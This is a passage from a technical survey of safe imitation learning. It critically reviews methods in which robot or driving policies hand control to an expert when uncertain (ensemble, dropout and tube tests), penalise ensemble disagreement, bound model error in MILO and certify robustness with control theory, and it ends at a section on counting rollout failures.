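They compared the tests separately on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks. The pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so they could map where each test let the novice act. They set the thresholds so that both tests let the novice act in the same share of states. The doubt test did so near the recorded states, while the discrepancy test did so in scattered patches, including dangerous ones where the novice's action happened to match the expert's.

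In another experiment, they fixed the thresholds in advance and counted a failure whenever a run left the region from which the expert could still bring the pendulum to rest. With the doubt test alone, no run failed in 30 repetitions of six rounds. If those 180 runs were independent, this would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.7 per cent. With the discrepancy test, some runs failed at both thresholds they tried, and tightening the threshold reduced failures but slowed learning. The discrepancy test let the novice act in many times more states than the doubt test did, but the novice learned faster under the doubt test, so the extra caution did not deprive it of useful experience.

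On HalfCheetah, with five networks and 100 repetitions per setting, the doubt test produced a better novice than the discrepancy test for the same loss of combined reward. Using both tests always raised the combined reward, but it improved the novice at only one of the five settings, and only slightly. The discrepancy test is still useful because the doubt test allows errors of any size in familiar states. At the parked lorry, for example, networks trained on squared error would all steer 0 with almost no variance, so the doubt test would leave the novice in control and it would hit the lorry. An expert steering +1 would trigger the discrepancy test.

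### Familiar states that are still dangerous

Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails where an expert has to pass close to danger, as every driver does at the lorry. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot moving cutlery towards someone's mouth. The state is familiar, but a small error could hurt the person.

ThriftyDAgger uses ensemble variance to measure novelty and adds an estimate of risk. A separate network learns Q, the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal under its current policy, and the risk is 1 − Q. The robot asks a person to take over if either measure exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when its action is close to the person's and the risk is below a lower threshold, which avoids rapid switching.

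The person supervising the robot specifies how often she is willing to intervene, say 5 per cent of the time, and the program sets each threshold so that 5 per cent of previously visited states exceed it. Since either measure can trigger a call, between 5 and 10 per cent of those states would trigger one.

Because of the discounting, the risk measure can rate a state as dangerous just because it is far from the goal. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to finish in 100 steps has a Q of only 0.37 and therefore a risk of 0.63.

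Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on inserting a peg in simulation and routing a cable with a real robot. Every attempt at both tasks succeeded when a person could still intervene after training. In a study with ten people, each person supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved people's performance on the concentration task by 58 per cent and the robots' performance by 80 per cent.

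### Learning when to hand over

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, learn by trial and error the uncertainty threshold at which the expert takes over from the novice. The expert is a model predictive controller, a program that plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The novice is a dropout network that also predicts the noise in its own output, and it drives until its uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

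Lee and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find the threshold. The program draws candidate thresholds from a normal distribution, tries each in a run that includes something unexpected, keeps the best, and fits a new distribution to them. The reward is one point for every step the novice drives, plus T points if a run of T steps succeeds, because a reward for success alone would favour a threshold of 0, with the controller always in charge.

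In the first test, balancing a pole on a cart, they changed the cart's mass partway through a run or, when the novice saw only images, added an unfamiliar object to the picture. They also tested a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car that steered from camera images at 5 metres per second and met an obstacle it had not seen in training. In each task, the learned threshold returned control early enough for the controller to recover.

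This scoring leaves little margin for safety. A successful run earns at least T points and a failed one at most T, which is sensible. But among the successful runs, those with the latest handover score highest, so the search favours the highest threshold that still just works. A faster car or a more difficult obstacle could then make the handover too late. Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty in the driving simulator already rose far later than they would have liked. The search also has to cause failures to learn where they begin, so it belongs in a simulator. (Calibrated alarm thresholds, which a later part covers, come from recorded runs instead.)

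### Blending actions instead of switching

Handing over control can itself be dangerous, because a person needs time to react and a sudden change of command can knock a moving robot off balance. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026; first posted in May 2025) therefore has the expert act all the time and combines the expert's action with those of the ensemble. Depending on how the candidate actions are spread, the result lies closer to their median, their mean or the midpoint between the extremes. More disagreement gives the expert more weight. Training also keeps the ensemble's spread near a chosen limit, and slowly varying noise adds variety to the data.

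Kobayashi compared CubeDAgger with EnsembleDAgger on three simulated robots, using 21 random seeds. With a loose discrepancy limit, EnsembleDAgger lost a lot of reward during data collection. With a tight limit, it kept the reward but learned a policy that coped poorly with random disturbances. CubeDAgger's policies coped better than EnsembleDAgger's did with either limit, and its reward during collection rarely fell below the experts' worst score.

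Kobayashi then taught a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net, in 30 one-minute episodes. With EnsembleDAgger, the novice took control early in the episodes and made mistakes. The person overreacted to regain control, and the sudden switches led to collisions with walls. Kobayashi stopped after one trial because of the strain on the person. With CubeDAgger, he completed three trials and missed only two balls during training. The finished policies collected all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. CubeDAgger didn't reduce the number of expert actions, since the person supplied one at every step, or 54,000 in half an hour.

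Blending also brings back the problem of the parked lorry, which a switch would avoid by following either the novice or the expert round one side. Suppose the expert steers +1 and all ten of the novice's networks predict −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the limit on spread is also 0.1, Kobayashi's formulas give the expert 71 per cent of the weight, but the combined action is only about 0.16, which is nearly straight ahead.

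### Staying inside a tube

In *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) decide when the expert should take over without using the novice's uncertainty. Before training, they run the expert many times and, for each moment, fit an ellipsoid around the states it is likely to occupy. Together, the ellipsoids form a tube through time. The novice has control until the state gets too far from the tube's centre, and the expert then has control until the state is well inside the tube again.

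The main baselines were EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with a separate threshold for returning control. Lemmel and colleagues counted how often control changed hands before the novice could do each simulated task alone. The counts in their main text and appendix disagree:

| Task | Switches, main text: EnsembleDAgger / TubeDAgger | Switches, appendix: EnsembleDAgger / TubeDAgger | Final reward: EnsembleDAgger / TubeDAgger |
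|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 220 / 187 | 235 / 10 | 8,066 / 7,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 109 / 84 | 66 / 30.5 | 10,790 / 9,135 |
| Double pendulum | 0 / 0 | 188 / 0 | 8,666 / 9,360 |
| Pendulum | 284 / 32 | 155 / 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

TubeDAgger never needed more switches than EnsembleDAgger, and it needed fewer than LazyDAgger on all four tasks in both sets of figures. The size of the saving is very uncertain, since on Ant it is 15 per cent in one set and 96 per cent in the other. The appendix also lists 171.5 switches but zero expert actions for LazyDAgger on Ant, which is impossible if both figures use the same units. Lemmel and colleagues claim that TubeDAgger maintained the same reward, but it scored 15 per cent less than EnsembleDAgger on HalfCheetah. They did not count failures during training, so these results show more about convenience than about safety.

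Because the tube depends on time, a delivery car held up for thirty seconds at a red light would be far behind the ellipsoid for that moment, and the expert would have to take over for no good reason. Lemmel and colleagues list this need for time alignment as a limitation. The ellipsoids can also contain unsafe states. If some drivers pass a lorry on the left and others on the right, the ellipsoid around them has the lorry in the middle, where the novice is classed as safest. Lemmel and colleagues suggest checking the tube against known unsafe states and collecting more expert data if it overlaps them, but more drives round both sides would not remove this overlap.

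### How far to trust the spread

A common criticism of dropout is that its spread need not shrink as data arrive. The smallest possible network shows why. It has one weight w and turns an input x into the action wx. With dropout rate d, the input is either switched off, with probability d, or multiplied by 1/(1 − d) to keep the average at wx. The standard deviation of the output is

|wx| · √(d/(1 − d)),

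which contains nothing about the amount of data. With d = 0.05, as on HalfCheetah, an action of 1 has a spread of 0.23 after twenty drives and after twenty thousand. An action near 0 has almost no spread, even in a state that no recording resembles.

Larger networks can do better because they can distribute the computation across many units, which reduces the noise. Lee and colleagues also adjust the dropout rates during training. On HalfCheetah, DropoutDAgger's novice learned about as well as the others, so a persistently wide spread did not keep it from getting enough useful experience there. Lee and colleagues' tests are less reassuring. Larger unfamiliar objects raised the uncertainty, but with colour images the uncertainty estimate was so sensitive to an object's colour that they switched to greyscale.

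Menda and colleagues (2018) compared dropout with ensembles directly. They fitted each to eight noiseless points on a wavy curve and judged by eye that the ensembles looked most like a Gaussian process. But they used only one curve, and because they rescaled every method's spread to the same total, the test could not show whether the spread had the right size.

Ensembles have a different weakness, because their members can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose member k's error is b + e_k, where b is common to all members and e_k is specific to member k. The variance between members measures only the spread of the e_k, so if b is large and the e_k are tiny, the ensemble is badly wrong but its variance is close to zero. Shared errors are likely because the members have the same data, design and training objective. For instance, they could all learn that a driver who is braking keeps braking,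 and then all stay stopped at a green light.

Kobayashi's scooping robot may be a real case. EnsembleDAgger gave its novice control only when the members' spread was at most 0.1, yet the novice made obvious mistakes. His ensemble shared every layer except the last, which made common errors more likely than among separate networks. The pendulum results count against the criticism, since ten separate networks had no failures under the doubt test alone, but a pendulum with a two-dimensional state is a very easy case. Training on different random samples of the data, as ThriftyDAgger does, should make the members less alike, though it can't remove an error that runs through all the recordings. (Other methods use the same disagreement as a cost during training, which the next part covers.)

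Checking the novice's action against the expert's would catch many of these common errors, but it requires an expert action at every step, as in SafeDAgger*, DropoutDAgger and CubeDAgger. Menda and colleagues suggest that EnsembleDAgger saves queries because it needs the comparison only when the doubt test passes. But when that test fails, the expert has to act anyway, so no query is saved.

This is easy when the expert is a program, as in most of these experiments, but people find it tiring and do it badly. *HG-DAgger* points out that people who label actions without being in control are likely to give worse labels, because the system seems to lag behind their commands. Zhang and Cho raise the same objection to DAgger. Kobayashi's experiment suggests that constant involvement can be comfortable if the person's commands always have some effect, although it tested only one task in half-hour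 sessions.

After training, the learner's actions usually can't be compared with the expert's, because the expert would have to supply every action and the learner would save them no work. The remaining tests are the ensemble's variance, ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, SafeDAgger's second network, Lee and colleagues' threshold and the tube. Each can miss an error that the expert would have noticed at once.

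## Penalising disagreement between policies or dynamics models

DAgger's successors use disagreement within an ensemble to decide when the expert should take over. When only recorded demonstrations are available, the same disagreement can serve as a penalty. A policy penalised for entering states where the ensemble members disagree will learn to avoid those states or to return to ones where they agree.

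Policies in an ensemble disagree where the recordings leave it unclear what the expert would do, while dynamics models disagree where the data leave it unclear what would happen next. Suppose trainee drivers often ran onto a grass verge but the expert never did. Dynamics models trained on the trainees' logs could accurately predict how the car slides on grass, but policies trained on the expert's drives would have no basis for agreeing on how to get off it.

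### Disagreement between policies

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, train five policies on different random resamples of the demonstrations. The cost of taking action a in state s is the variance of the probabilities that these policies give it:

C(s,a) = Var_i[π_i(a|s)].

If all five give a left turn a probability near 1, the cost is close to 0. If they give it 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the cost is 0.08. A new policy π then minimises

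E[‖π*(·|s) − π(·|s)‖] over the expert's states + E[C(s,a)] over π's own states and actions,

where π* is the expert and the double bars measure the distance between two sets of action probabilities. The left-hand term is ordinary cloning. The right-hand term is a reinforcement learning problem, so the policy takes later costs into account. A car that drifts left and then spends thirty steps in unfamiliar states pays for all thirty, which gives it a reason to correct the drift early.

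DRIL needs no further help from the expert, but it must interact with the environment. The program can estimate the right-hand term only by running the policy and seeing which states it visits, and the published training curves for Atari games extend to 20 million steps. A car that made ten decisions a second would have to drive for about 23 days without stopping to take that many steps. It would also crash, because the penalty discourages an unfamiliar state only after the policy has visited it. DRIL is therefore suited to a simulator, or to a robot whose failures do little damage.

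### A bound that depends on where the policies agree

Brantley and colleagues prove that the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

3uκεH,

where u is again the most loss that one wrong action can add. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, a policy class that contains the expert, and an optimiser that always gets within ε of the best achievable value.

The new quantity, κ, measures how well disagreement separates the states the expert visits often from the rest. For any set of states U, let α be the largest factor by which some policy in the class could visit a state in U more often than the expert does, and let β be the lowest variance that the ensemble gives any action in any state outside U. Then κ is the smallest value of α/β over all U. It is low if, for some U, the expert visits the states in U often and the policies disagree clearly everywhere else.

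Brantley and colleagues calculate DRIL's bound for a three-state problem that Ross and Bagnell had used to show quadratic growth. The expert never visits one of the states, so the ensemble's probabilities there are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with a variance of about 1/12. No policy can visit the other two states more often than the expert, so α is 1 and κ is at most about 12. One wrong action adds a loss of 1, so the bound is 36εH, compared with εH² for cloning. DRIL's bound is lower for any horizon above 36 steps, and at 500 steps it is about a fourteenth of cloning's.

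The bound's weak point is β, which depends on the single worst state outside U. If all five policies agree on an action in even one reachable state that the expert never visits, β is 0 when U excludes that state and α is infinite when U includes it. The bound is useless in both cases, so it gives no protection against shared errors, the main weakness of ensembles.

### What the penalty achieved

In 500 simulated trials of the three-state problem for each setting, DRIL's loss stayed low and hardly grew with the horizon, even with one demonstration. Cloning did well on average but very badly in some trials. However, the comparison disadvantaged cloning, because the cloned policy was drawn at random from a posterior. After one demonstration, that posterior gives the correct first action an average probability of only two-thirds, whereas an ordinary fit would give it a probability of 1.

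The evidence from Atari is stronger. Brantley and colleagues tuned DRIL on Space Invaders, then used the same settings for five other games. DRIL beat cloning in most games and for most numbers of demonstrations, and often matched the expert with only a few. They could not get GAIL to beat cloning on these games. On six continuous control tasks, cloning was already strong, and DRIL did about as well on most of them and clearly better only on a two-legged walker.

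They also removed parts of the method in three games, using three demonstrations of each:

| Version | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL with an ensemble | 556 | 287 | 2,033 |
| DRIL with dropout | 581 | 205 | 2,125 |
| Variance used directly as the cost | 422 | 71 | 1,266 |
| Variance cost without cloning | 102 | 78 | 538 |
| Cloning alone | 257 | 3 | 690 |

The full method replaces the variance with a clipped penalty, which is +1 if the variance is above the 98th percentile of its values on the demonstrations and −1 otherwise. Brantley and colleagues suggest that a penalty that is always positive teaches the policy to end the game early to avoid further penalties. The clipped penalty does the opposite, because it rewards the policy with one point for every step where the variance is not above the threshold. Survival tends to go with a high score in these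 games, so part of DRIL's gain may come from this bonus rather than from steering the policy back towards the expert's states. The bound also applies to the unclipped penalty, which did much worse.

Staying in familiar states isn't enough, which explains the poor results without cloning. Brantley and colleagues describe a corridor with a reward at the far end, where the demonstrator mistakenly steps back from the last door one time in ten. A policy that always steps back there stays within the recorded states and actions, so it incurs almost no variance penalty, but it never gets the reward. The cloning term penalises this policy for stepping back more often than the demonstrator did.

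### Scoring plans with several models

Tigas, Filos and colleagues start from a practical complaint: a policy that reports high uncertainty about the best action has not thereby found a better one. Tigas, Filos and colleagues, in *Robust Imitative Planning*, therefore use disagreement to choose between whole plans while the car is driving. Their method, RIP, trains several density models on expert drives. Each model q_k takes the car's observations x and gives the probability density that an expert would follow a path y. The planner then looks for the path with the highest value of

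combine_k [log q_k(y|x)] + log p(goal|y),

where the last term favours paths that end near the destination. The operation "combine" can be an average, or the minimum for a planner that trusts only the most sceptical model. For example, suppose three models score three ways through a roundabout:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −12 | −11 | −8 | −12 |
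| Tight against the island | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| Slowly round the outside | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A planner that uses only model 1 drives over the island. Averaging the scores selects the tight path, and the worst-case rule selects the slow one. The scores measure how closely a path resembles expert driving, not how likely it is to end in a crash, so the worst-case rule protects the car only if at least one model gives the dangerous path a low score.

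*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) tested this in a driving simulator. All the demonstrations came from a rule-based autopilot in one town, and the test roads had features missing from that town. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or having an accident.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
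|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with navigation commands | 65.7% | 60.0% | 20% |
| One density model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42% |

The three ensemble rows are the most informative because they differ only in how the planner combines the models' scores. Using the highest score from any model gave the worst result on roundabouts, so the gain comes from caution and not simply from having more models. Averaging did almost as well as the worst-case rule, and better on hills. On roundabouts, the best version still failed in 29 of 50 runs. These runs covered only five pairs of start and destination, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 50 independent runs.

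Filos and colleagues also compared predicted paths with real drives in Boston and Singapore. In each city, the worst-case rule predicted the final position with about 9 per cent less error than a single density model. They could not control how the recordings were split, so this test doesn't show how well the method works on unfamiliar roads.

To make planning fast enough for a moving car, Tigas and colleagues chose from a library of 128 typical four-second paths instead of searching over all paths, which was 400 times faster. Filos and colleagues later found that the library did noticeably worse than a full search in unfamiliar scenes, presumably because it was built from familiar roads and had few good paths for new ones.

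The car can also use the variance of a plan's scores to decide when to ask for help. Filos and colleagues found that, in 50 scenes that led to a crash, the variance four seconds before the crash was a useful warning, whereas a single model's likelihood was not. A version called AdaRIP asks the driver to take over when the variance is too high and learns from what the driver does. Its success rate rose with the number of these demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that it needs many of them and is prone to forgetting what it learned earlier.

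### Practising inside a learned model

DRIL's policy has to practise in the real environment, and RIP's policy never practises at all. In MILO, which Chang and colleagues proposed in 2021, the policy practises inside a dynamics model. MILO uses a small set of the expert's state-action pairs and a large "offline" set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The policy that collected the transitions may be much worse than the expert. The delivery company might have a few minutes of recordings from its best driver and a year of logs from trainees. The trainees' decisions are poor examples to copy, but their logs show how the car responds to the wheel and the brakes.

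MILO works in three steps:

1. Fit a dynamics model P̂ to the offline transitions.
2. Build a penalty b(s,a) that is large where those transitions say little about what action a does in state s.
3. Inside the model, find the policy π that minimises

max over f of { E_π,P̂[f(s,a) + b(s,a)] − E_expert[f(s,a)] }.

Here f is a candidate cost function. An adversary searches for the cost function that makes the policy look worst compared with the expert, and the policy changes to close that gap while avoiding the penalty b. Without b, the policy could exploit errors in the model. For example, if no trainee ever took a certain bend at 90 kilometres per hour, the model might wrongly predict that the car holds the road at that speed. The policy would then learn to take the bend that fast to match the expert's average speed.

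### How large the penalty should be

The theory needs a function σ(s,a) that is at least as large as the model's error. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state must be at most σ(s,a) for every state and action at once. That difference can never exceed 2. Chang and colleagues set the penalty to

b(s,a) = H · min(σ(s,a), 2).

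The factor H is there because one wrong prediction can put the policy in the wrong place for all remaining steps. The paper gives σ for three kinds of model.

With a finite number of states and actions, the model simply counts. If the data contain N(s,a) examples of action a in state s, then

σ(s,a) = √[(|S| log 2 + log(2|S||A|/δ)) / (2(N(s,a) + λ))] + λ/(N(s,a) + λ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and λ is a small constant. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, σ is about 0.64 after 100 examples and 0.063 after 10,000. With no examples the formula gives more than 2, so the penalty takes its maximum value.

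In a *kernelized nonlinear regulator*, the next state is a linear function of known features φ(s,a) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation ζ. Then

σ(s,a) = (β/ζ) √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ),

where Σ adds up φφᵀ over the offline data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and β sets the width of the confidence interval. This is small when the data contain many examples with features pointing in the same direction as φ(s,a), even if that exact state never occurred. A car that has braked at 40 and at 60 kilometres per hour can have low uncertainty about braking at 50.

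For a Gaussian process, σ comes from the posterior variance, which has the same formula as in the kernel methods above. Chang and colleagues print σ as β/ζ times the variance, which seems to be missing a square root. A confidence interval should scale with the standard deviation, as it does in their own formula for the regulator, which is the special case of a linear kernel. Where the variance is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1, so copying the printed formula would make the penalty ten times too small.

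### Covering the expert's path and nothing else

Older guarantees for learning from fixed data usually assumed that the data covered every state and action that any policy might reach. For a car, this would include driving along the pavement and into the canal. MILO needs only *partial coverage*, which means that the offline data must include what the expert does. Chang and colleagues measure this by

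C = max over (s,a) of d_expert(s,a)/ρ(s,a),

where d_expert is the share of the expert's time spent on each state-action pair and ρ is that pair's share of the offline data. If the expert spends 1 per cent of the time turning left at a certain junction and the trainees only 0.01 per cent, that pair has a ratio of 100. A million offline samples would still contain about 100 examples. If no trainee ever turned left there, C is infinite and the guarantee disappears. (For the regulator and the Gaussian process, C compares directions in feature space, so it can stay finite even if some exact pairs are missing.)

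The penalty makes partial coverage sufficient. Because b is at least as large as the error the model can introduce into the cost, a policy's cost in the model plus its penalties is never much below its true cost. The expert's policy is one of the candidates, and training picks the candidate with the lowest total, so the chosen policy's total can't be higher than the expert's. The expert's total is low if the model is accurate along the expert's path. The model can be very inaccurate everywhere else, because the penalties raise the total of any policy that goes there.

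The data don't have to show good driving, and the penalty doesn't measure how good the driving is. If the trainees crashed at one corner often enough, the model will accurately predict how a crash there unfolds, and the penalty for crashing will be small, so only the comparison with the expert keeps the policy from crashing there.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the true cost function is one of |F| candidates. With n expert pairs, Chang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learned policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

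8H² · E_expert[min(σ(s,a), 1)] + 2H √(log(2|F|/δ)/(2n)).

The expression on the left comes from errors in the dynamics model, averaged over the expert's states and actions. The one on the right comes from having only a sample of the expert's behaviour.

Take a horizon of 100, 1,000 candidate cost functions and δ = 0.05, so that the bound holds with 90 per cent probability. The most that any policy could lose is then 100. To keep the expert-data error to 10 or less, n must satisfy

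200 √(10.6/(2n)) ≤ 10,

which takes about 2,120 pairs. The formula assumes that these are independent draws, whereas successive moments of one drive are very similar, so 2,120 consecutive frames would not do. Having a million candidate costs instead of a thousand would raise the number only to about 3,500, but halving the error would take four times as many pairs.

The term for model error is much harder to keep small. It equals 80,000 times the average of σ over the expert's states and actions, so keeping it to 10 requires that average to be at most 0.000125. In the world with 100 states and 4 actions, that would take about 2.5 billion examples of every state-action pair on the expert's path. With 10,000 examples of each, the term comes to about 5,000, which is fifty times the largest possible loss.

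These figures could not be used to certify a car, but the bound is useful because it shows how each source of error grows with H. The error from the expert data grows only linearly, while the H² factor applies to the error from the offline data, which are cheaper to collect. Foster and colleagues later obtained a bound for cloning that is also linear in H and likewise assumes that the policy class contains the expert, so the linear growth is no longer the clear advantage over cloning that it seemed to be in 2021.

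### Five simulated bodies

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each had a million offline samples from a policy much weaker than the expert. The expert data were tiny, only 100 state-action pairs for the humanoid. The table gives MILO's score as a share of the expert's, first with the original offline data, then with data from a policy about half as good, and finally with data from a random policy:

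| Task | Original data policy's score | MILO, original data | MILO, weaker data | MILO, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

With the original data, MILO came close to the expert on three tasks and beat cloning on all five, whether cloning used the expert pairs alone or both sets. Cloning both sets failed because it gives a trainee's mistakes the same weight as an expert's decisions. Given one full expert trajectory, MILO also reached the expert's level on Walker2d and Humanoid. The comparison somewhat favours MILO, since Chang and colleagues deliberately kept the expert data too scarce for cloning. They note that cloning can master these tasks from a single full trajectory.

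They also set the penalty to zero. On Hopper and Walker2d, the two tasks in the main text, MILO generally did worse and trained less steadily without it. They report this only as learning curves, without numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of MILO's success comes from the penalty and how much from having a dynamics model to train in.

The most worrying result is the effect of weaker data, which cut the HalfCheetah score from 0.96 to 0.01 but hardly changed the Ant score. Chang and colleagues used the data policy's score as a stand-in for coverage, and these two tasks show that it is a poor one. Coverage depends on whether the data include the expert's states and actions, which a mediocre policy may or may not visit. An engineer with a year of trainees' logs can't calculate C without knowing where the expert goes, and a hundred expert pairs give only a rough idea. The company's data could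 have the same problem as HalfCheetah's, and the company could discover this only when the car drives badly.

### Calibrated uncertainty and the ensemble used in practice

None of those five experiments used a σ for which the guarantee holds. The practical version of MILO trains several neural networks g_i from different starting weights and sets

b(s,a) = max over i, j of ‖g_i(s,a) − g_j(s,a)‖,

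the largest distance between any two predicted next states. This is cheap and works with complicated dynamics, but it measures something different. The theory needs an upper limit on the distance between the model and the truth, whereas the ensemble gives the distance between one model and another. The penalty therefore misses any error that the networks share.

The units also differ, because the theory compares probabilities while the ensemble compares positions and speeds. In a deterministic simulator, the true next state has probability 1, so a network that predicts a single next state and misses by a millimetre has a total difference in probability of 2, the maximum and the same as for a much larger miss. The only valid σ would then be 2 almost everywhere, which would make the bound uninformative. The ensemble's distance is more sensible here because it is small when the miss is small,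 but no theorem in the paper covers it.

The practical version departs from the theory in other ways. It replaces the list of candidate cost functions with the maximum mean discrepancy, adds a cloning term, and improves the policy in small steps that may never reach the best one. So the guarantee gives a reason to penalise uncertainty, and the experiments show that a rough version of the idea can work, but they don't test the guarantee.

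### Certificates from control theory

Recent work tries to get a usable certificate by assuming more about the physical system. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, bound what they call the total imitation gap:

max over t of E‖X_t − x*_t‖.

Here x*_t is the state the expert would be in at time t in a known model of the system. X_t is the state under the learned policy of the real system, which is subject to disturbances and unmodelled forces. The method splits the gap between x*_t and X_t into a part caused by imperfect imitation and a part caused by differences between the model and the real system, and handles each part with a separate tool.

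They use Taylor series imitation learning (TaSIL) for the copying error. It matches the expert's actions and their derivatives, meaning how each action would change if the state changed slightly. Suppose every recording shows a car exactly on the centre line, steering 0. A policy that always steers 0 fits those actions perfectly and never corrects a drift. If the expert would steer back by 0.5 for every metre off the line, the policy can learn this from the derivative even though no recording contains a drift. This seems to be the information the learner lacks in Simchowitz and colleagues' proof, where it can't distinguish between two worlds. Derivatives are available when the expert is a program but not from recordings of a human driver, so the method is mainly limited to copying an existing controller.

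An added adaptive controller, L1-DRAC, compensates for the difference between the known model and the real system. It uses the model to predict the system's state, compares this with the measured state, attributes the difference to a disturbance, and adds a smoothed correction to the policy's action. It needs no training data. It is "distributionally robust" because its guarantee limits how far the whole distribution of the system's states can move from the intended one, without assuming that the disturbances follow a particular distribution.

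The certificate is the sum ρ_TaSIL + ρ_L1. The copying part, ρ_TaSIL, shrinks roughly like (log n)/n as the number n of expert trajectories grows, so going from 20 to 200 trajectories would cut it to a little under a fifth of its value. The controller's part, ρ_L1, doesn't depend on n, so more demonstrations can't bring the certificate below ρ_L1.

### What the certificate assumes

Gahlawat and colleagues need several facts about the system in advance:

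- The unknown forces and noise grow no faster with the state than known limits allow.
- Under the expert, any two trajectories of the modelled system converge at a known rate, wherever they start.
- The policies and their derivatives change smoothly with the state, again within known limits.
- The model fits the expert's own trajectories almost perfectly.

Convergence is the strongest of these. At a rate of 0.5 per second, two cars that start a metre apart must be within 37 centimetres of each other after two seconds. This is reasonable for an aircraft holding a course, but it fails for drivers passing the parked lorry. A driver slightly left of centre passes on the left and one slightly right passes on the right, so their paths move apart, and no smooth policy describes the choice between them.

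Gahlawat and colleagues also acknowledge two problems. The controller's guarantee requires the learned policy's trajectories to stay within known limits, which TaSIL doesn't ensure. They avoid this by measuring the gap against the recorded expert trajectories rather than the wider distribution of starting points those trajectories came from. The controller also needs convergence under the learned policy, but the assumption covers only the expert. They argue that the controller can treat the difference between the two policies as one more disturbance.

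Their test used a simulated system with four state variables and 20 training trajectories. TaSIL alone imitated the expert well in the undisturbed model but became unstable when they added disturbances. With the adaptive controller, the gap stayed bounded over 100 runs. They give no numerical value for the certificate, so it is unclear whether it would be close to the observed gap or, like MILO's bound, far too large to be useful.

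Even a tight certificate would limit only the distance from the expert. If the expert drives half a metre from a canal and the certificate allows a gap of a metre, the car could still end up in the canal. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) addresses this by changing how the policy trains. It keeps the same two-part design, but the policy learns to match the expert under the worst distribution of states within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the expert's path. This distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Training also adds a penalty whenever the conditional value-at-risk of crossing a safety limit is too high.

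For straight boundaries, this penalty has a simple form. With m boundaries and an allowed risk of δ, the policy has to keep a margin of

ρ √(m/δ)

from each. Two walls and a 5 per cent risk give a margin of 6.3ρ, so a radius of 5 centimetres means staying 32 centimetres away. At a 1 per cent risk, the margin is 71 centimetres. Straight boundaries also limit the shapes that the method can handle. They can describe a corridor or the inside of a room, but not a road with a lorry in the middle, where the safe area lies on both sides of the danger.

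They tested the method on a simulated drone, using ten trajectories from an expert planner that flies in a circle of radius 0.8. Two walls just touch the circle, so exact imitation leaves no room for error. The standard TaSIL policy crossed into the unsafe area both with and without disturbances, and still did so after they added the adaptive controller. The new policy followed the circle closely where there was space and moved away from it near the walls to stay safe. They show these results only as plots and don't count how many runs crossed a wall.

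This is a sensible demonstration, but not a certified system. The safety term is a penalty rather than a hard constraint, so training can accept a higher penalty in exchange for closer imitation. More seriously, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ by experiment, although the design requires the radius that the adaptive controller guarantees. That radius depends on the learned policy, which in turn depends on the radius used in training, so neither can be determined first. They leave this problem to future work.

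## Testing and monitoring policies with rollouts

Engineers can also run a policy many times and count its failures, which gives a usable number where MILO's bound does not. Each run from a starting state is a *rollout*. Counting works for any policy and needs no reward function or uncertainty estimate, only an agreed definition of failure. Rollouts usually take place in the real world or a simulator. (They can also take place inside a learned dynamics model, as MILO's do, but the count then includes the model's mistakes.)

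### Counting failures

Suppose the delivery car completes n independent test drives without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. With 95 per cent confidence, the engineers can rule out every p that makes this probability 5 per cent or less. Ruling out rates of 1 per cent and above takes 299 drives, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05, and ruling out rates of 0.1 per cent and above takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, after n drives without a failure, the engineers can rule out failure rates above 3/n.

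A failure makes the test longer but doesn't invalidate it. With one failure, the engineers need 473 drives to claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, and with two they need 628. But they must decide in advance how many drives and failures to allow. If they start again after every failure until they get 299 clean drives in a row, even a bad car will pass eventually. A car that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt, and a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Retraining between attempts produces a new policy, so earlier clean drives no longer count.

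Most published robot tests are too small for such claims, including Valletta and colleagues' 20 trials per task.

### Different starting conditions

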